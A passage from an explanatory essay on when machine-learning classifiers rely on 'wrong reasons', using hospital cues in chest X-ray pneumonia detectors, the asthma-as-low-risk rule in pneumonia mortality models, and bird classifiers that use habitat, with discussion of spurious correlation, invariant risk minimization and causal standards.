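If one office reads X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH and wants to see the likeliest cases first, the hospital helps. The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled images, well above its score at either hospital alone, probably because it had learned the difference in rates. For this use, nothing is wrong with the cue as long as the rates stay the same. (A doctor who already knows the local rate should not count it again on top of a score that includes it.)

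The hospital can't affect how patients are ranked within Mount Sinai, because it is the same for all of them, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. The network trained on both collections scored 0.805 there, almost the same as the network trained on Mount Sinai alone. But similar cues can still affect predictions within a hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without a single error, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

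The cue may not explain the fall from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 in Indiana, because comparisons between hospitals inflated the pooled score, and a test at one hospital system contains far fewer of those, if any. A fairer comparison is with the networks trained at a single hospital, and the network trained on images from both hospitals did better in Indiana than either of them. Only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so these differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the cue did harm.

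In a further experiment that isolates the cue better, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the two hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
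| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on the pooled images. The networks trained on the four unbalanced groups all did worse in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced group. The Indiana scores have wide, overlapping margins of error, and Zech and colleagues did not test them against each other, but the pattern suggests that the cue misleads the network at a new hospital. Some Indiana images may happen to resemble Mount Sinai's, so the network scores them higher for reasons unrelated to the lungs. A network that can rely on the hospital may also learn less about lungs.

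### What newer studies found

Recent networks still often do worse at new hospitals, but how much worse varies widely. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. One design trained on NIH images scored 0.921 at the NIH and 0.516 at Stanford, little better than guessing. Another scored 0.913 at the NIH and 0.895 at a Spanish hospital. The drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the design. A network trained to identify which collection an image came from was almost always right, so the cue that Zech and colleagues found is also present in these images.

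Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained on NIH images and tested at Stanford, but found only a small loss. One network's AUC, averaged over eight conditions, fell from 0.857 to 0.824. At two hospitals in Hanoi, its average over ten conditions rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues tested against labels agreed by several radiologists, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels a program had extracted from reports. Two radiologists who checked a sample of the extracted Stanford labels agreed with only about half of them. Poor labels cannot fully explain the difference, though, because networks trained at Stanford scored up to 0.848 against the same kind of label.

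A network with a good AUC can also fail seriously. AUC measures only ranking, but a clinic that wants a yes or no needs a threshold. Chapagai and colleagues kept the thresholds they had chosen at the NIH. At Stanford, the network caught 0.8% of patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at the NIH, even though it still ranked such patients reasonably well. *NeuroPlast*, published in August 2026, reports the opposite error. A pneumonia detector trained on children in Guangzhou still caught 99.4% of cases in images from Qatar and Bangladesh but wrongly flagged about 41% of the healthy people.

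Moving to a new hospital would produce both results if it shifted all the scores up or down together. Such a shift keeps the ranking the same but moves many patients across the threshold. A cue that doesn't affect the ranking can therefore still make many yes-or-no decisions wrong. Neither study shows that recognising the hospital caused the shift. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using a local sample to choose new thresholds before use.

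Classifiers can also do better on images from a new hospital than on those from the old one. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition to detect rare conditions, every method did better on the outside NIH images than on the Spanish images from the main collection. The organisers warn against concluding that the problem is solved, since the NIH set had only 79 images and a different mix of conditions.

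### A definition with the deployment written in

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* offers a definition that fits these cases well. It divides the input into a core feature, c, and another feature, s. With y for the label, s is spurious if two conditions hold:

- In training, P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c). Someone who already knows the core feature can predict the label better by also knowing s.
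- In deployment, P(y | c, s) equals P(y | c). Knowing s adds nothing.

Let c be the appearance of the lungs, s the hospital, and y the pneumonia label. In the pooled training data, knowing s as well as c helps a great deal in predicting y. If the network is deployed on the same pool, the hospital is not spurious, because it helps just as much there. The hospital is spurious if the network is deployed only in Indiana, because s is then the same for every patient and adds no information. The network and its training data are identical in both cases, so whether the hospital is spurious is undefined until the deployment distribution is specified.

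A critic also cannot choose the "core" feature arbitrarily. Suppose someone labels the hospital as core and the lungs as suspect. The lungs still help to predict pneumonia in Indiana, so they do not meet the second condition for being spurious.

The definition has two weaknesses as a test for wrong reasons. It does not distinguish harmless cues from misleading ones. The hospital adds no information when ranking patients within Mount Sinai either, but there it does no harm. The definition also misses cues that reverse. In the coloured digits experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, colour agreed with the label in only 10% of test images. Anyone who knew about the reversal could use colour to predict the label very well, so colour carries extra information in that deployment and is not spurious by this definition. Yet a network that learned the old relationship fails badly. A better test would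 check whether the relationship learned in training still holds, and not only whether the feature is informative.

Even so, the definition partly answers the claim that whether a reason is wrong depends on what the designer wanted. If a clinic in Indiana installs a network meant for New York, the accuracy of its scores there does not depend on what the designer intended.

A deployment has to be specified by its patients as well as its hospital. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) calls this tube a typical shortcut. Doctors everywhere use such tubes, so a network that detects them may do well at many hospitals. But it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Like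 the surgical ink on skin lesions, the tube reflects a judgment that the network is supposed to help doctors make. The deployment standard gives the right verdict here only if the deployment distribution consists of patients whose diagnosis is still open, and specifying that distribution requires knowing what the prediction is for.

### Can stability replace a named deployment?

Developers often don't know where people will use a classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues propose looking for relationships that stay the same across several environments, such as different places, times or measuring conditions. In their account, a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The goal is a rule f whose error is low even in the worst environment:

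minimise, over rules f, the maximum of R_e(f) over all environments e

Here R_e(f) is the rule's average error in environment e. Developers cannot compute this, because they have data from only a few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore split the rule into two parts. A representation, Φ, extracts features from the input, and a classifier, w, turns those features into a label. The method they tested on the coloured digits, called invariant risk minimization, solves this problem:

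minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments, subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each of them

The sum rewards accuracy. The constraint excludes features whose relationship to the label changes between environments, because the best way to use them would change too. In practice, the method replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows as w moves away from the best classifier in any environment.

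This seems not to require a named deployment, but somebody still has to choose the environments, and the pneumonia data show how much depends on that choice. Suppose a developer treats Mount Sinai and the NIH as the two environments, and suppose the cloudy patch is equally strong evidence of pneumonia at both. A representation that contains only the lungs fails the stability requirement, because the best prediction for the patch is 72% in one environment and 6% in the other. Adding the hospital, which is the contested cue, satisfies the requirement, because a single classifier can then predict 72% for X-rays with the marks of Mount Sinai and 6% for those with the marks of the NIH, which is the best prediction in each place.

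The developer could instead use two of the artificial groups, one with nearly all the pneumonia at Mount Sinai and one with nearly all of it at the NIH. The hospital's relationship to the label reverses between these groups, so the constraint excludes the hospital. The overall pneumonia rate is 5% in both groups, so the patch by itself indicates about a 21% probability of pneumonia in each, and the constraint allows the lungs. The images come from the same two hospitals as before, but dividing them differently reverses the result.

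Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two random halves of a dataset reveals no more than an i.i.d. test does, while splitting by an arbitrary variable can destroy the relationship the developer wants to find. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) gives an example in which comparing two environments fails to reveal an unstable feature that would show up if each were divided in two.

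One might hope that an algorithm could find the right division by itself. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two features, and two possible histories of the same data:

| | Feature 1 agrees with the label | Feature 2 agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| First history | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
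| Second history | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

Feature 1 is stable in the first history and feature 2 in the second. But mixing the environments in equal parts produces exactly the same data in both histories, so no method can determine from these data which history is true. In each history, both features are right 63.75% of the time, only feature 1 is right 11.25%, only feature 2 is right 21.25%, and neither is right 3.75%.

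Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured digits. A method that infers its own environments scored 67.2% on new data when shape was the stable feature, but 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. Extra information such as the date or location of each example can sometimes substitute for known environments, but it has to vary in the right way.

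Once the environments are fixed, anyone can check which relationships hold across them, so stability is not just a matter of taste. Arjovsky and colleagues also limit which environments count. They allow roughly any change that leaves the average label the same given its direct causes. That limit depends on what causes what, which a developer can be wrong about, but it still replaces a single specified deployment with a specified family of them.

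### Why no rule works everywhere

No rule can work in every possible environment, so requiring one to do so does not avoid the choice. For any rule that assigns one label to each input, there is a possible population in which every input has the opposite label and the rule is always wrong. A detector that relies on the lungs therefore has the same worst case as one that relies on the hospital, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer either.

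The same problem arises in less contrived populations. In a ward where heart failure explains every cloudy patch, a detector that relies on such patches would raise only false alarms. Bell and Wang compare the problem to the "no free lunch" theorem from search and optimisation, under which no method beats another on average across all possible problems.

Researchers often try to restrict the requirement to "natural" changes or "real-world" conditions. Bell and Wang point out that this doesn't specify whether a natural change means photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation may hold for one but not the other.

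## Asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients

In the X-ray case, the hospital was a bad cue wherever relying on it made the predictions less accurate. An older project on pneumonia produced a rule that was accurate for the patients it described but would have been dangerous to use. According to the rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk for anyone with pneumonia.

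### How the rule came to light

In the mid-1990s, a group based mainly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their largest dataset covered 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record listed 46 findings from the patient's admission, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used these records to compare eight methods of predicting death. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

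One of the eight methods was a program that produced readable rules, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a set level. The asthma rule came from the same kind of program, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana, who had been part of the original project, gives more detail in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The team asked its doctors about the asthma rule at their next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They thought hospitals considered asthma so dangerous that they had probably admitted these patients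 at once, often straight to intensive care, and that the treatment had worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The 1997 paper does not mention the asthma rule, and the doctors' explanation was an informed guess that nobody seems to have tested. The evidence for the pattern itself is stronger, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same records with a different kind of model.

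The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the results. On the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not inspect the networks for similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore continued only with models that people could read, including logistic regression. Logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

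The 2015 model is readable in a similar way. It has a graph for each finding, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score, and a few for pairs of findings. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two hard-to-read methods. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the score. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

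### Accurate for an insurer, unsafe for a hospital

The researchers tested their models on patients from the same hospitals, who had received the same kind of care. In those records, patients with asthma were more likely to survive, so a model that used asthma scored better. The test therefore could not reveal the problem, just as the horse benchmark could not reveal reliance on the source tag.

Unlike the tag, asthma could keep predicting correctly for as long as the model was in use. An insurer estimating how many patients will die needs to know how patients fare under the care that doctors actually give. If doctors keep sending asthma patients to intensive care, the correlation will hold, and the deployment standard gives no reason to object to it. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before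 anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

A hospital would use the predictions to decide what care each patient gets. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so the models learned to predict death in hospital. Cooper and colleagues and Ambrosino and colleagues both state that applying such predictions to home treatment requires assuming that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If the doctors' explanation is right, that assumption fails for asthma patients, whose risk was low because of the care they received in hospital.

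To separate the questions involved, suppose that every asthma patient currently goes to intensive care and every other patient goes to an ordinary ward.

| Patients | Care | Deaths | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | How many asthma patients die under present care? |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10% | How many other patients die under present care? |
| With asthma | Ordinary ward | 20% | How many asthma patients would die without intensive care? |

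The insurer needs only the 5% and the 10%, which are both in the hospital's records. The 20% is missing from the records because no asthma patient was left on the ward. A hospital deciding whether asthma patients need intensive care has to compare 5% with 20%. To decide whether to send them home, it also needs their death rate at home.

In a group of 100 asthma patients and 900 others, current care leads to 5 + 90 = 95 deaths. If the hospital moved the asthma patients to the ward because of their low predicted risk, there would be 20 + 90 = 110 deaths.

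Deleting asthma from the model would not fully solve the problem. The 2015 model's scores are log odds (the logarithm of the odds of dying), so a 10% risk corresponds to a score of about −2.2. In the invented hospital, the model would subtract 0.75 for asthma, which lowers the predicted risk to 5%. Without that adjustment, it would predict 10% for asthma patients, the same as for everyone else, but their risk on the ward is 20%. To predict 20%, the model would have to add 0.81. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score, but these repairs lead to different predictions, and the records don't show which is right.

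Caruana also advises developers to keep suspicious features during training and edit the model afterwards. If they removed asthma first, the model might learn part of the same pattern through a related finding such as wheezing, where people would be less likely to notice it.

Van der Linden's *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* presents the asthma model as another case of the Clever Hans effect, alongside the horse and the source tag. But unlike the tag, which a horse detector should ignore, asthma should affect a model that helps decide which patients go home. The fault is that the model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk instead of higher risk.

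### What statisticians mean by "spurious"

Another possible diagnosis is that the correlation between asthma and survival is spurious. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* traces the history of the term in statistics. In the 1890s, Karl Pearson contrasted spurious correlations with those that reflect causation. In 1926, Udny Yule wrote about correlations that are flukes and would disappear if one observed the two quantities for long enough. In 1954, Herbert Simon argued that spurious correlation calls for a precise definition of causality that researchers can apply. Two years later, Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two quantities are correlated and neither causes the other, a third causes both. The paper gives the example of hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and crime. If hot weather fully explains the correlation, then among days with the same temperature,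 knowing ice cream sales doesn't help predict crime.

A common way to define causation precisely is in terms of intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside while the rest of the system works as before. Bell and Wang explain that, on this view, a correlation is causal if intervening on one variable changes the other. Closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime, so the correlation between the two is spurious.

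At least three causal structures could explain why fewer asthma patients died in the pneumonia records:

| Structure | Why fewer asthma patients die | If doctors began treating asthma patients like everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths | More asthma patients would die |
| Common cause | People who see a doctor regularly are more likely to have asthma on their records and to get early treatment for pneumonia | Nothing would change, because doctors already do |
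| Selection | Doctors admit asthma patients even when their pneumonia is mild, so those in hospital are less ill | Those with mild pneumonia would go home, probably safely |

The selection structure can produce the same death rates as in the invented hospital. Suppose that half of all pneumonia cases are mild and never fatal, and 10% of the severe half are fatal. Doctors admit everyone with severe pneumonia, but admit mild cases only if the patient has asthma. Then 5% of the asthma patients in hospital die, and 10% of the others. In this version, asthma has no effect on anyone's risk and nobody receives intensive care, so sending home the asthma patients with mild pneumonia would do no harm.

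We may therefore be unable to tell from the records alone whether the asthma rule is dangerous. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about one of their methods, which searches for causal diagrams that fit the data. They note that several diagrams can fit equally well, and that these are equivalent for predicting deaths but not for predicting the effects of treatments.

### Whether wrong reasons are the non-causal ones

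The statistical definition suggests a simple standard that gives the wrong answer for asthma. Under this standard, a classifier's reason is wrong if the feature does not cause the outcome, so the verdict depends on a fact about the world rather than on what designers want.

If the doctors' explanation is right, asthma lowered the death rate by getting patients into intensive care. The total effect of asthma is the difference it makes by all routes combined. In the invented hospital, this is 5% minus 10%, a reduction of 5 percentage points, provided that the two groups of patients are otherwise alike. The direct effect is the difference asthma makes when the type of care stays the same. On the ward, this is 20% minus 10%, an increase of 10 points. Intensive care then lowers the death rate of asthma patients from 20% to 5%, a reduction of 15 points, so the total effect is 10 − 15 = −5 points.

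Asthma is therefore a cause in this example, and "asthma lowers the risk of death" correctly states its total effect under present care. A standard that rejects only non-causal features would allow the rule that alarmed the team. A standard could instead require the model to use the direct effect, but this has no single value. If everyone were in intensive care, asthma might raise the death rate by much less than 10 points. An insurer also would not want the direct effect, because it leaves out the care that patients receive.

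The standard also rules out features that doctors have good reason to use. In the 2015 model, a high percentage of bands, a type of white blood cell, raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues explain that bands are a sign of bacterial infection, and that bacterial pneumonia kills more often than viral pneumonia. The infection causes both the bands and the deaths, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but a doctor who worries about a high band count is not worrying for the wrong reason.

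Other non-causal features are acceptable for one use but not for another. The 2015 model lowers the risk score of patients with no recorded blood urea measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The missing test doesn't itself lower a patient's risk, but an insurer can rely on it as evidence of the doctor's judgement. A hospital that wants the model to help form that judgement can't rely on the missing test, for the same reason that a skin cancer classifier shouldn't rely on a surgeon's ink marks. The cue would also disappear if the hospital began testing everyone.

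### The causal question behind a decision

A better version of the causal standard is based on the effects of the decision instead of the feature. A doctor can't change whether a patient has asthma, but can change the patient's care. The relevant question is how likely the patient is to die if treated at home, and how likely if treated in hospital.

The usual notation marks an intervention with the word "do". P(death | asthma) is the share of asthma patients in the records who died. P(death | do(home), asthma) is the share who would die if doctors sent all asthma patients home. For a patient with findings x, the decision depends on the difference

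P(death | do(home), x) − P(death | do(hospital), x)

On this account, asthma is a wrong reason for sending someone home if it lowers the model's predicted risk but not the patient's actual risk at home. It is a good reason for an insurer to predict fewer deaths among patients whose care will not change. Band counts are acceptable if they help show who would be in danger at home, even though they don't cause that danger.

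Once the decision is specified, whether the model's reason is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, including the designer's, just as a network's accuracy at a particular hospital doesn't. If a hospital uses an insurer's model to choose whom to send home, its asthma patients are in danger regardless of what the designer built the model for.

Naming the decision does require some choices. The project's researchers counted patients as survivors if they were still alive in hospital after 60 days. Ambrosino and colleagues also had to assume that patients at low risk of death would do well in other ways, such as returning to their usual activities.

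Someone also has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients marked as low risk to die. To meet that limit, Ambrosino and colleagues had to weight one error, marking a patient who died as low risk, 30 times as heavily as the other, marking a survivor as high risk. The resulting rules marked 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. They classified only 45% of test patients correctly, compared with 90% for the rules chosen when both errors counted equally. People can reasonably disagree about whether 30 is the right weight, but the number of asthma patients who would die if treated at home doesn't depend on which weight they choose.

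A more serious difficulty is that the causal question may have a definite answer that nobody can find. Cooper and colleagues write that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital. They reject this experiment as unethical because it would send home some severely ill people who would have done better in hospital.

The project later used a second dataset of 2,287 patients treated either at home or in hospital, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents a separate scoring system, derived from 14,199 inpatients and then checked on 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. Such data show what happens to people treated at home, which hospital records cannot. But doctors chose who went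 home, and they presumably chose the asthma patients who looked safest. Even if those patients did well, the others might not have done well at home.

In the asthma case, doctors could interpret the pattern because they already had reason to think asthma dangerous. For chronic lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues had only a suspicion and called for further investigation. They also warned against reading their graphs causally. A graph might change if somebody added or removed another finding, and they could not tell whether a jump in risk at about age 86 came from overfitting or from doctors treating very old patients differently. A readable model helps people notice a strange pattern but not identify the causal structure that produced it. This lack of evidence doesn't make the notion of a wrong reason ill defined.

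### Predictions that change the care they describe

A defender of the deployment standard could reply that the asthma rule fails in deployment if deployment includes how doctors treat patients once the model is in use. In the invented hospital, the model predicts that 5% of asthma patients will die, the hospital moves them to the ward, and 20% die. Researchers call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. The defender would say that the rule is wrong because it is inaccurate for patients treated according to the model's predictions, and that no separate causal standard is needed.

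The reply depends on predicting how doctors will respond to the model and how that will affect patients, which is already a causal question. Waiting for new data doesn't avoid that question. Suppose the hospital retrains its model each year and gives asthma patients intensive care only when the latest model rates them as high risk. After a year on the ward, their recorded death rate is 20%, so the new model rates them as high risk and the hospital returns them to intensive care. Their death rate falls to 5%, the next model rates them as low risk, and they go back to the ward. Each model describes the previous year's patients correctly, but every other year, 15 more of every 100 asthma patients die than would have died in intensive care.

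A harmful prediction can also become and remain accurate. Imagine another group of patients, of whom 50% die with intensive care and 80% without it. A model correctly predicts a 50% risk under present care. Doctors conclude that intensive care does little for these patients and stop offering it, and 80% then die. When the hospital retrains the model, it predicts 80%, which is correct as long as doctors keep withholding treatment. The model is now accurate for the population in which doctors use it, so it passes the deployment test, even though 30 in every 100 of these patients die who would have lived with treatment. To detect the harm, one has to compare their death rates with and without intensive care.

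Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial that would measure harm of this kind. It would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model's advice, then compare how many of their patients died or became seriously ill and how many they treated at home. Doctors could still admit any patient they thought was in danger, so the trial would not send patients home at random. It would show whether using the model helped or harmed patients overall, but the researchers would also have to compare results for asthma patients separately, because a benefit to other patients could hide harm to this group.

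## Bird species and the habitat behind the bird

In the asthma case, a critic could point to patients the rule would endanger. When a classifier recognises a bird partly by the water behind it, critics usually object that the water is irrelevant to the task. Bell and Wang found this kind of justification in more than a third of the papers they surveyed. But birdwatchers also take habitat into account. Some researchers try to stop classifiers from using it, while others supply it on purpose.

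### Waterbirds pasted onto forests

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The backgrounds were either water (oceans or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training pictures, 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background.

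A network trained in the ordinary way reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on new pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average was still high because the researchers weighted it by the training proportions, and the unusual combinations were rare in training. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land, so a network could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

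The team then trained networks to minimise the error in whichever of the four groups was doing worst. This had a limited effect at first, because the networks fitted every training picture perfectly, which left no error to reduce in any group. It worked better with a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit.

| Settings | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
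|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

A further adjustment for the size of each group raised the worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, while the average fell to 93.7%.

Somebody has to define the groups for the method, and Sagawa and colleagues say they used prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to do so. The method can reduce a network's reliance on the background, but it can't show that the reliance was a mistake. In the training pictures, a water scene is 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird, so it is strong evidence of a waterbird if the bird is hard to make out. The background is useless in the test pictures only because the researchers put each kind of bird on water and on land equally often.

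The link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds also does not depend on where birds really live. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, made a copy called Citybirds that replaced water and land with urban and rural scenes. To measure how much a correlation adds to a task's difficulty, they compared an ordinary network with one trained to give rare groups more weight, and checked which better predicted the labels in the worst group. Waterbirds and Citybirds both scored 1.32 on this measure. Waterbirds therefore tests whether a network can ignore an arbitrary background, and the result is not evidence about whether habitat is a good reason for identifying a real bird.

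### A place that helps to name the species

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, took the opposite approach and gave their system extra information about the surroundings. They use the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look alike but live in different parts of Europe. One network estimates the probability of each species from the photograph. Another estimates how likely each species is to occur at that place and time of year, which it learns from records of sightings. The system multiplies the two:

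P(species | photograph, place) ∝ P(species | photograph) × P(species | place)

The sign ∝ means the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the photograph alone suggests a European toad with a probability of 60% and a spiny toad with 40%, but spiny toads are nine times as likely at that location. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the European toad and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the spiny toad. After rescaling, the spiny toad has a probability of 86%, so the system names it.

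The extra information made the system much more accurate on plants and animals:

| Collection | Categories | Photograph only | With place and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 (plants and animals) | 8,142 | 60.2% | 72.7% |
| iNaturalist 2017 (plants and animals) | 5,089 | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| NABirds (North American birds) | 555 | 76.1% | 81.5% |
| YFCC (everyday objects, place only) | 100 | 50.2% | 50.7% |

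The NABirds photographs had no recorded locations, so the researchers paired each one with a sighting from a public database of bird sightings. Location made almost no difference for objects such as iPods, which are found everywhere. It still helped when larger images gave a better view of the animal, raising accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 from 66.2% to 77.5%.

The formula assumes that once the species is known, the photograph contains no further information about the location. Mac Aodha and colleagues concede that the background may contain such information, in which case the system could count the habitat twice. If a toad's body fits both species equally well, but the scenery and the coordinates each favour the spiny toad by nine to one for the same reason, the correct probability is 90%. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%. So even a developer who wants to use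 habitat may have a reason to keep the image classifier from using it.

### Two tasks with the same labels

The two projects seem to disagree about whether habitat is relevant to identifying an animal, but they can both be right if their tasks differ. One task is to name the bird in a photograph using whatever helps. The other is to identify the species from the bird's body. Both tasks can use the same photographs and labels, so the training data do not show which task a developer has in mind.

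The difference matters when an animal turns up outside its usual range. Suppose people photograph 1,000 toads in a region where 990 belong to a resident species and 10 to a newcomer that looks similar. A classifier that uses only the body is right 90% of the time for both species. It correctly labels 9 of the newcomers but mislabels 99 residents as newcomers, so it makes 100 errors. A classifier that also uses the region can factor in that residents are 99 times as common there. Even when the body looks like a newcomer's, the odds are still 11 to 1 in favour of a resident, so this classifier labels every toad a resident. It makes only 10 errors, but these are all 10 of the newcomers.

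The second classifier is much better for someone who wants to know what is in a photograph. But a biologist who wants to find out whether the newcomer has arrived can learn nothing from it, because its answers would be the same if there were no newcomers. The first classifier gives the biologist 108 photographs to check, 9 of which show the newcomer.

Whether a feature is relevant to a task therefore depends on more than the designer's decision. Once somebody has specified the task of naming toads, a designer who thinks location is irrelevant is mistaken, and the iNaturalist results are evidence of this. The user's task may also differ from the one the designer planned for, as it did when the hospital wanted to use an insurer's model. The task itself is still a matter of choice. "Classify these birds by species" describes both tasks equally well, and a critic who calls the background irrelevant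 has usually assumed the second.

This ambiguity disappears in the Waterbirds test because the background carries no information about the bird. The best way to identify the bird is therefore to look at its body.

### Asking people what belongs to the object

Some researchers have tried to decide which features are relevant by asking people who had no part in designing the classifier. Singla and Feizi (2021) developed this method in *Salient ImageNet*, using part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it.

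The researchers began with a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because the units in its last internal layer tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they picked the five units, or features, that contributed most to the network's score. For each feature, they showed paid online workers five photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and versions of the photographs altered to strengthen the pattern. The workers also saw a definition of the class and some example pictures, and said whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair of class and feature, and if at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers recorded the feature as spurious.

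Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Based on the workers' answers, they classified 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious. These pairs covered 357 classes, and for 15 classes all five features were spurious.

The workers' answers don't depend on what any designer wanted, and a designer could be wrong about whether a pattern lies on the object. But Singla and colleagues didn't ask the workers whether a classifier should use the pattern. They supplied the rule that anything outside the object is spurious, and they allow that such features can be useful. For example, a bright flame may hide a matchstick but is still good evidence that one is there.

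Whether a feature is judged spurious also depends on the class. Mountains are spurious for the alpine ibex but core for "valley", and *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that flowers are core for the daisy but spurious for the monarch butterfly. This is consistent with the method, since a feature can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another, but it means that no single list of spurious features can apply to every class.

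The class "drake", meaning a male duck, shows how much the judgment of a classifier can depend on the researchers' rule. A standard network labelled 95.4% of these pictures correctly. When Singla and Feizi added visual noise to the area of any one spurious feature, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise over any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The network names ducks in ImageNet photographs well, but apparently mostly by their surroundings. That is a serious fault if the program is meant to identify the bird by its body, but if it is meant only to name the bird, it is a fault only if users will photograph ducks in other surroundings.

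Plumage and habitat are both evidence of a bird's species. One test of whether a feature is more than evidence is whether changing it changes the correct label. A duck is still a duck if it is moved from a lake to a car park or dyed green, so the water and the bird's colouring both fail the test. This undermines a defence of the rule on the grounds that the body makes a bird a duck while the water is only evidence. Plumage is usually better evidence than habitat, and it stays with the bird when the bird moves, but those advantages concern reliability, not what the word "duck" means.

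### Hummingbird feeders without hummingbirds

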